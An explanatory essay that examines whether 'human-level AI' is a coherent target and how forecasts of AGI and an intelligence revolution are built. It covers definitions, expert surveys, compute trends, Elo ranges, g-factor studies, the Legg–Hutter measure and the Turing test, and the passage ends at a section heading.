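# Is human-equivalent artificial intelligence a coherent target, and how have forecasts of an intelligence revolution been reached?

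## What do "human-equivalent AI" and "intelligence revolution" mean?

Human-equivalent artificial intelligence, or human-level AI, is AI that matches a human across mental work. An intelligence revolution is a change in the economy and society, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, that machines would cause by doing most mental work. Forecasters have predicted dates for such events since the 1960s, and current predictions are more than a century apart.

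When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, responded that "AGI has arrived". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad rather than narrow ability. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the AGI era began with this model, the last one or the next one. In October, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was still two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The economist Robin Hanson expects a much longer wait. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put AGI at least a century away, and perhaps several. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated reply written when the text generator GPT-3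 was news, he gave even odds that AGI would arrive by about 2150.

Hanson was judging older systems than Huang was, but that does not fully explain their disagreement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that Astra itself fell short of conventional definitions of AGI and met only one or two of the ten points on his own list. He also complained that Huang had declared victory without defining AGI. Huang had offered a definition earlier in the year, which R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) describes as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. One can therefore accept that AGI exists in Huang's sense and still believe that nothing close to human-equivalent AI does.

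### The targets

The term AGI first appeared in a paper about future weapons, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Such a system had to be able to take over from a brain in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but it did not have to be conscious. Gubrud also wrote of "human-equivalent AI", though he expected real systems to evolve through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

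Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, did not know of this paper when he coined the same term in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts the history and quotes the book's definition. It covers systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied complex problems, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown when the systems were built. The definition does not mention humans. AGI has therefore had two meanings almost from the beginning, one based on replacing people and the other on generality at any level of ability.

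The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on because some researchers felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). The scope of AGI later narrowed too. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had expected machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. But robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Systems could meet that definition and still be unable to do a good deal of human work.

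Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those models. Demis Hassabis thinks it did not, because he requires both generality and the highest human level of ability. In a January 2026 interview, reproduced in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he said AGI must have every human cognitive capability, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart, as well as physical skill. He has since proposed an "Einstein Test", described in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), in which a system is trained only on what people knew by 1911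 to see whether it derives general relativity. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within a similar span of years, but a system could meet that description and still fail the Einstein Test.

Surveys need more precise definitions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about full automation of labour, which exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern "feasibility, not adoption". The survey's forecasts gave a 50% chance of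 HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, even though the two targets look nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

The words "more cheaply" affect which systems qualify. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) asks whether a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level. Perhaps it does if the concern is whether a machine might do something dangerous, but not if the concern is the labour market, because nobody would pay that much to employ it. The same page points out that a machine at least as good as a human at every skill would be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" system in that strict sense would be superhuman in practice. Whether human ability forms a single level is disputed.

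Superintelligence exceeds all of these. Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. It could be one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

### Ability, use and transformation

A forecast that names one year for "AGI" may refer to any of three events: a machine gains an ability, people put the ability to use, or the use transforms society. Decades can separate them. In 1987 the roboticist Rodney Brooks watched a talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2012. By the summer of 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks argues from such cases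 that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, that hardware takes longer, and that the technologies that reshaped the world economy did so only after more than fifty years of deployment at scale.

Recent AI has spread faster than that. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 was running at 47 billion dollars a year, after growth that may be the fastest of any industry of its size. This is good evidence that businesses find AI useful, but much weaker evidence that it can replace their staff. Wiblin notes that the best models succeed about half the time on clearly specified software tasks that would take a skilled person 12 to 24 hours. They complete about a third of these tasks every time, a third sometimes and a third never, so an employer can get a lot of work from them and still need its staff.

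The events need not happen in a fixed order either. People already use systems that lack many human abilities, and AI Impacts warns that the effects forecast for human-level AI may appear before any system technically qualifies as human-level.

### The Industrial Revolution and the intelligence explosion

Hassabis has compared AGI to an Industrial Revolution ten times as large and ten times as fast, unfolding over a decade instead of a century (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, 2026). He uses the figures to convey scale and gives no calculation for them in the article.

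Hanson gives a mechanism for faster growth. A typical factory, he says, produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything they need, the economy could double every few months, but they also need workers, and the human population takes decades to double. That limit disappears once factories can make human-level AI that is as cheap to rent as a worker. The world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, could then double about every three months, sixty times as fast. Gubrud identified the same bottleneck in 1997, when he wrote that people, not materials or technology, set the scale of production.

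Hanson thinks human-level AI is more than a century away, yet he expects it to change the world faster than almost any other technology has. Brooks's estimate of fifty years is based on technologies that people had to build, sell and install, while Hanson's estimate of a few months is based on the assumption that machines will do the building and installing themselves. The historical record is evidence against a fast transformation only while human labour sets the pace. Hanson's argument also requires the AI to be cheap enough, since human-level AI at ten billion dollars a year would not start such a transformation.

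Unlike the argument about factories, the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on machines becoming cleverer. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI, and the idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. Good (1962) thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine like a human baby to cost many times more than that, but a machine like a baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than one like an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

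Good made this argument more precise in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (published 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

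Nobody did, but the missed date does not refute the argument, which is about what would follow from such a machine, not when one will exist. The argument is weaker in its step from better machines to an explosion. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, machines that design machines will produce steady progress or even a slowdown. The argument also relies on just one human ability, so a system that was excellent at AI research and hopeless at nursing could start the process. For this reason, AI Impacts notes, some people say "human-level" when they mean human-level at AI research. On that reading, an explosion could come before human equivalence, and HLMI could follow soon after.

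### What goes into a dated forecast

Many forecasts are expressed in terms of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten thousand of these chips perform nearly 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. That might be the compute for training a model, the stage in which developers adjust its internal numbers on large amounts of data. Running the finished model takes further compute each time someone uses it. If an answer needs 10¹⁵ FLOP, one chip produces it in a second, and the compute used for training would have been enough for some 86 billion answers. In one real training run, OpenAI used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems to train Astra, according to a statement by Huang in The Free Press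 Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* (2026).

Training compute mainly affects what a model can do, while running costs mainly affect whether it is cheaper than a person. Wiblin estimates that the price of compute has fallen by around 30% a year over the past decade. At that pace, a system that costs ten times as much as a human worker would match the worker's price in about six and a half years, and one that costs a thousand times as much would do so in about nineteen, even if the software did not improve. The decline is not guaranteed to continue, though. The rent for Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026 because demand exceeded supply.

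Each of these small calculations has the parts that every dated forecast shares: a target, a measure of the distance to it, and a rate of progress. Where progress is exponential the arithmetic is short. If today's systems fall short of the target by a factor *G*, and the measured quantity doubles every *D* years, the wait is

*t* = *D* × log₂ *G*.

Bostrom's 1997 case for superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century drew on Moore's law, which he stated as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or fifteen years, and a millionfold increase takes about twenty, or thirty years. An error of a factor of a thousand in the required increase therefore moves the date by only fifteen years, while a doubling time of three years instead of eighteen months turns thirty years into sixty. Forecasts made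 this way can tolerate large errors in the required increase only if the forecaster has chosen the right thing to measure.

Forecasters disagree on what to measure. Hanson measures the share of the world's pay that goes to AI rather than to human workers, and finds that it is very small and has risen very slowly. Others measure the length of task that a model can complete, which by Wiblin's account doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and has doubled every four months since, or eightfold in a year. Hassabis mostly lists what is missing, such as better memory, more consistent reasoning and continual learning (continuing to acquire knowledge and skills after training has ended). Such a list has no doubling time, so turning it into a date takes judgement. Hassabis's own estimate was five to ten years in December 2025 and two to three years in October 2026.

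Forecasts are usually given as a median, the date that the forecaster thinks arrival is equally likely to fall before or after. Someone who gives a 25% chance by 2032, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2080 has a median of 2040. That person isn't predicting arrival in 2040 itself, and sees a 25% chance that the machine won't have arrived by 2080. Hanson's 2150 is also a median. He described his uncertainty around it as wide, but was fairly sure that nothing would happen within thirty years.

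Assumptions about memory, hardware and cognition affect a forecast by changing the estimated distance to human-equivalent AI or the rate of progress towards it. Memory may mean the storage needed to hold what a brain holds, which is a quantity of hardware, or the ability to retain new experience, which may require a discovery. Hardware affects the distance through the amount of compute the target requires, and the rate through how quickly compute becomes cheaper. The most contested assumption is whether more compute will supply the missing cognitive abilities. Forecasters who believe it will can extrapolate a date from a hardware trend, but those who believe new ideas are needed must also estimate how long those ideas will take, with no trend to extrapolate from.

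## Is there one level at which a machine equals a human?

There is probably no single level at which a machine equals a human, because people differ too much to supply one standard, abilities do not combine into one score, machines gain different abilities at different speeds, and humans may not be general thinkers. A weaker standard avoids these four problems by requiring only that a machine be at least as good as a given person at every task on a given list. Forecasters can try to predict when a machine will meet it.

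### Which human?

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a technology company that announces a human-level AI and lets the public try it. The system cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that most people cannot do these things either, so the system is human-level, as promised.

Customers would feel cheated by a "human-level" machine if they had a more capable human in mind. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) points out that the phrase "performs at the level of a human" does not specify which people, with what schooling and tools, doing which tasks in how much time. The online essay *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* adds that no human would meet a standard of being the best at everything. Its readers proposed comparing machines with the average person, or with anyone above the bottom tenth. One of them, a physics graduate, was not confident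 of meeting the standard that a forecasting platform had set for parity between humans and machines.

Machines reached human-level chess somewhere between 1957 and 2006, depending on which human they are compared with. A beginner has an Elo rating (a score based on results against other players) of around 800, an average player about 1,500 and a professional about 2,200. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program seems to have played at about the beginner's level, though the sources for that are poor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not establish that it had a higher rating. In 2006 the Swedish Chess Computer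 Association rated the program Rybka at 2,902, above any human before or since.

Other games took decades too. Grace estimates that AI took more than 33 years to go from beginner to superhuman play in English draughts (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*) and more than 30 in Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years from beginner to high professional level. Image classification was much faster, taking three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

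Katja Grace, who also led the 2024 survey of AI researchers, based a forecast on the earlier part of this record in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015). She argued that if machines usually take decades to cross the human range in one skill, general AI will probably take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. If machines cross the range slowly in each of many skills, and at different times, they should not cross it quickly in all of those skills combined.

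Grace also gave reasons why general AI might be different. Doubling the hardware of a chess program adds only 30 to 60 Elo points. In people, brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about a third, and from this Grace estimated, very roughly, that doubling brain size would add about 300 points. The range from beginner to Carlsen is about 2,100 points. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, a machine that gains 300 points per doubling crosses that range in about ten years, while one that gains 60 needs more than fifty.

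One reader of the essay objected that a chess grandmaster differs from a beginner in training as well as general ability, and that most of the 2,100 points between them may come from training. If so, the human range of general ability could be narrow, and a machine improving in general ability could cross it quickly. Grace's evidence is therefore good for single skills but weak for a system that learns many skills by one method.

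People differ in ability, but "human-equivalent" can be defined by a standard such as the median adult or the median professional in each field. Machines would reach each standard at a different date.

### Can abilities be added up?

Even if the standard is one particular person, a machine may be better than that person at some things and worse at others. No one can then call the two equal without giving each a total score.

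Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, rejects the idea of intelligence as a ladder, with animals on the low rungs, people higher up and AI climbing past them. If the ladder existed, Kelly writes, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a horse by intelligence. There is no evidence for any such order. Squirrels remember for years where they left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but they are dim in other ways. Kelly therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

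*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes the argument more carefully. To give a system a single intelligence score, someone has to sort mental work into types of task, weight each type, test the system on all of them and choose a rule for combining the results. Each step allows many reasonable choices. A system might score 3.56 under one scoring model, but there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. This ability comes in degrees along a huge number of dimensions, and no fact about the world determines how much each dimension should count.

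This is a problem for forecasters as well as philosophers, because plotting AI intelligence as an exponential curve requires a quantity for the vertical axis. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, forecasters partly invent that quantity.

A machine that is at least as good as a person at every ability gets at least as high a total under any set of weights, and one that is worse at every ability gets a lower total. But if a machine has a jagged cognitive profile, meaning it scores far above human level in some abilities and below it in others, some weights will put the machine ahead and others will put the person ahead.

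Psychologists have long replied that abilities are not independent. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single number can therefore summarize a lot about a person's abilities, and researchers can calculate the weight of each test from the data rather than choose it by taste. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first principal component (the weighted total that captures the most variation among test-takers) typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human scores.

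The figures for AI are higher. In the same paper, one component explains 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds 79.4% among frontier models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 tests rank models. The median correlation between two tests is 0.73, and it falls only to 0.68 when the tests belong to different categories.

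Not every analysis finds a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that separated comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, with comprehension accounting for 33% of the shared variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* itself found almost no correlation (0.04) between one programming test and one test of difficult general knowledge, although such correlations were calculated from as few as five models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second dimension after accounting for the dominant one, and named it after Anthropic's Claude models.

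Even if a single factor explained all the variation in machines' abilities, it would not define a human level. Suppose machine A scores 10,000, 50 and 1 on three abilities, machine B scores 20,000, 100 and 2, and machine C scores 40,000, 200 and 4. The scores correlate perfectly, one factor explains all the variation, and C is the best at every ability. Yet if a person scores 100 on each ability, none of the machines resembles a person, and which one equals a person still depends on the weight given to each ability. Correlations among AI models are therefore evidence that one scale can rank the models, but not evidence of where people belong on it.

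Correlations between human abilities do not help define one level at which a machine equals a human, because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, they hold within one species. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but hardly anyone concludes that they have the other abilities that usually go with such a score in a person.

### What happens when abilities grow at different speeds?

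A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter to a forecast. Suppose humans score 100 in each of three skills, and a machine starts at 10,000 in arithmetic, 50 in reasoning and 1 in learning on the job. Its arithmetic score stays constant, while its reasoning and learning scores double every two years.

| Rule for "human-level" | When the machine meets it |
|---|---|
| The average of the three scores is at least 100 | At once |
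| The geometric mean is at least 100 | Year 1 |
| Two skills of the three are at least 100 | Year 2 |
| Every skill is at least 100 | After about 13 years |

The average starts at 3,350, almost all of it from arithmetic. Even with only 1% of the weight on arithmetic and the rest shared equally, the machine still starts at 125. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the three scores, is more sensitive to low scores and starts at 79. It reaches 100 after a year, when growth in two of the three skills has doubled the product.

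Reasoning must double once, which takes two years. Learning must grow a hundredfold, which takes 2 × log₂ 100, or about 13.3 years, by the formula in the previous section. By then reasoning has also grown a hundredfold, to 5,000, which is fifty times the human level.

All four rules are reasonable readings of "human-level", and all four are applied to the same machine. Under the strictest rule, the date when the machine qualifies depends entirely on its weakest skill, which is learning. A tenfold error about arithmetic would not change that date. If learning had started at 0.1 instead of 1, the wait would be 6.6 years longer, and if learning never improved, the machine would never qualify.

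This is why the first machine to match people at everything would be superhuman in practice. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, objects that the term "human-level" instead suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, similarly argues that making a chatbot match a normal human would require dumbing it down in some respects and improving it in others.

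Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such combinations of abilities "strange intelligence," and they expect AI to keep them. They warn against concluding much from one odd failure. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people also have blind spots, such as optical illusions that might seem ridiculous to a different kind of mind. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result in one field is poor evidence of ability in another.

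The example's figure of "fifty times human" makes sense for problems solved per hour, but most measures of ability have no such units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the case of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a mathematics test. The first is not 50% better at mathematics. Averages are vulnerable to this problem because stretching the scale of one skill changes the total. The strictest rule is less vulnerable because it requires checking only whether the machine does at least as well as the person at each skill. But a forecaster still needs units to calculate when the machine will match the person at the last remaining skill.

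For that reason, "at least human in everything" is a coherent target even if "equal to a human" is not. It requires a list of tasks and a human standard for each, but no decision about how much one task counts relative to another. High-level machine intelligence, as the surveys define it, is a target of this kind. Formal scoring schemes for AGI, by contrast, need weights or limits for their parts.

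Cost can be added to the list of conditions. Grace thinks a machine that reproduces human thinking at any price could plausibly come years earlier, and have less economic effect, than one that does so for the price of a human. If the machine in the example also starts out costing a thousand times as much as a worker, then at Wiblin's estimated rate its price would take about nineteen years to fall to the cost of a worker. The machine would have every skill it needs six years before then, so its price would determine when it meets all the conditions.

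The strict target may be met too late to be much use as a warning. An employer who needs arithmetic and reasoning, and has people to do the learning, could start using the example machine in year 2, about eleven years before it meets the strict rule. Kelly observes that after two hundred years of industrial machinery, no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. Yet machines took over most heavy labour. An intelligence revolution might likewise go far without any system that at least matches humans at everything.

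A commenter on the *Taboo* essay defended the vaguer term "human-level" as useful in hypothetical discussions of systems that are not obviously below or above people in their broad capabilities, while accepting that such systems may never exist. Everyday words like "adult" and "bald" are vague too, but people can use them because most cases are clear. In the worked example, the unclear period lasts thirteen years, and at no point in it does the machine look roughly like a person. That matters little if the dispute is over whether AI will match people this century or next, but it makes a dispute over 2028 or 2035 meaningless.

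### Are humans general?

Another objection is that human intelligence isn't general either. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, called general intelligence "complete BS". In Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), LeCun says that people think of themselves as general only because the problems they can imagine are the ones they can think about, and that there are many others they cannot imagine.

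LeCun's best illustration, which Yampolskiy quotes, is a thought experiment about the optic nerve. A surgeon cuts the million or so fibres that run from each eye to the brain and inserts a device that reconnects them in a random but fixed order. No information is lost, but the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the image. LeCun is sure that it would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. A learning program with no built-in assumption about which points are neighbours would do as well with the scrambled image as with the normal one.

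Yampolskiy turns the idea into a proof by defining an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Programs already estimate people's age and sex, and whether they smoke, from photographs of the retina, and they recover passwords from the sound of typing. If even one such task is impossible for any human to learn, humans are not general. To show that a task is beyond human learning, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person could learn it and checking whether 120 years would be enough. The argument is valid under that definition, but the definition is demanding because a single unlearnable task disqualifies an agent, however odd or useless the task may be.

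In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues apply the same idea to chess. They argue that Carlsen may be the greatest player ever, but ordinary computers now play far better, so he is good at chess only compared with other people. They conclude that evolution made humans specialists in what survival required. Instead of AGI, they would aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans cannot.

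Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis grants that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he argues that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He finds it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time and memory, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

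Hassabis's argument from Turing machines does not single out humans. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody takes that as a sign of human-level intelligence. The remark about inventing chess is more persuasive, because people did that within their actual limits.

Either way, the dispute is about the word "general" and does not count against human-level AI as a target. If humans are specialists with a limited set of abilities, a machine has less to match. LeCun accepts this in a remark that Yampolskiy uses as a motto, saying that there may be human-level AI even if there is no AGI. The argument does undermine the belief that human level is a natural landmark where narrow systems end and general ones begin. Without that belief, there is less reason to expect anything special to happen just as a machine reaches human level.

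Majumdar offers a mathematical version of the same conclusion. In this framework, anyone who claims that a system is AGI has to specify a set of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring and a budget of resources. The paper's first theorem is that a system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, Majumdar takes a task the system does well and one it does badly, sets the pass mark between the two scores, and puts all the probability first on one task and then on the other. A second theorem shows that a smaller change can also disqualify a system. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, replacing slightly more than 5% of them with a task the system always fails is enough.

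These proofs are correct and fairly easy, but they establish less than the paper's title suggests. They show that a claim about generality is incomplete without a distribution of tasks, not that all distributions are equally good. For economists, for instance, a distribution based on paid work is obviously more interesting than one consisting of a single impossible task.

### Is there a scale without humans?

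If the choice of tasks causes the trouble, one way out is to include them all. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried this. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, start from an informal definition that they distilled from psychologists' writings: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

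Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It may be a game of noughts and crosses or a whole simulated world.
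- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program.
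- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits counts for about a millionth. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they favour simple ones on the principle of Occam's razor, that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

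The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run exactly, gets the highest score. The definition doesn't refer to people, so human variety and specialisation aren't a problem for it.

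The weights, however, depend on the reference machine. For example, one agent might score 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while another scores 0.2 in the maze and 0.9 in the game. On one machine, the shortest program for the maze is 10 bits long and the shortest for the game is 12, so the maze counts four times as much. The first agent then wins by 3.8 to 1.7, in units of 1/4,096. On another machine the two lengths may be swapped, and the second agent then wins by the same margin.

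Legg and Hutter knew of this weakness. Changing the reference machine alters every program length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a fixed-size translator program can convert between any two machines. They hoped the choice between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

Nine years later, Hutter and Jan Leike showed how large the difference can be. Their *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs an environment in which the first action determines all later reward. One action leads to "heaven", the maximum reward for ever, and the other to "hell", no reward for ever. They give this environment 99.9% of the weight and all the others together 0.1%, which the rules of the measure permit. An agent that happens to begin with the heaven action scores above 0.999, while one that begins with the other scores below 0.001,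 no matter what else it can do. Leike and Hutter choose a heaven action that AIXI does not take, so AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent, scores almost zero.

They can also give a stupid agent a very high score. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, one can construct an environment that runs normally as long as the agent behaves that way and gives no reward once the agent deviates. If that environment has enough weight, an agent that does nothing gets almost the best possible score.

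The bound on program lengths does little to limit changes in a score, because a small increase in length greatly reduces an environment's weight. If the programs for every ordinary environment become ten bits longer, each environment's weight falls by a factor of about a thousand (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

A defender of the measure can answer that nobody would choose such a perverse machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their constructions are unnatural, but report that the search for a natural reference machine has so far failed. One could require the machine to have a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the same difficulty, with Model X and Model Y in place of reference machines. It is milder here, since two ordinary machines would probably produce the same ranking for most pairs of agents that differ greatly, but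 close comparisons could still depend on which machine is used.

The measure may also give too much weight to the wrong environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet those of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score. A hospital ward or a law firm would surely take far more than 100 bits, so an agent could fail badly in both with almost no effect on its score.

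The most serious gap for a forecaster is that nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter thought that people should do well in extremely simple environments, but that it was hard to say how they would do in more complex ones without experiments. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly either, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that produces an environment. Legg and Hutter suggested measures of complexity that are easier to compute for practical tests. But people would still have to take such a test before anyone could mark a human level on its scale, and researchers would again have to choose which people to test.

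## How can human equivalence be tested?

Researchers have proposed comparing machines with people in conversation, at work, in learning new skills and across the full range of mental abilities. Each proposal compares the machine with a different kind of person, so a machine could pass one test and fail another. A forecaster who predicts human-level AI therefore has to say which test the machine will pass.

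### Conversation

The British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced it with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with both players and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man plays against the machine. This version is closer to what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

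Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a billion bits of storage (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The corresponding minimum error rate of 30% was a forecast, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark. An interrogator guessing at random would be wrong half the time. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a harder version planned for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs. A program would have to fool half the judges for 30 minutes and handle sound and pictures as well as text.

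Turing chose typed conversation because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones and can cover almost any subject. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but a machine that gave the right answer at once might reveal that it was a machine. He conceded that the game may be too hard on machines, since a man pretending to be a machine would fail immediately through slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might think well in a way quite unlike a person's. He replied that this objection need not worry anyone if a machine does play well, but it still applies to a machine that plays badly, so failure is little evidence of what a machine can or cannot do.

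Passing the Turing test is also weak evidence of human equivalence. Five minutes of typed conversation cannot show whether a machine can finish a week's work or remember something it was told days earlier. The result also depends on the interrogator. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, point out that the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Language models already pass some versions of it, and the paper concludes that it cannot serve as a measure of AGI. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, finds it odd that critics complain that the test relies too much on behaviour and language and has too little to do with the physical world, but then call for even harder tests.

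### Work

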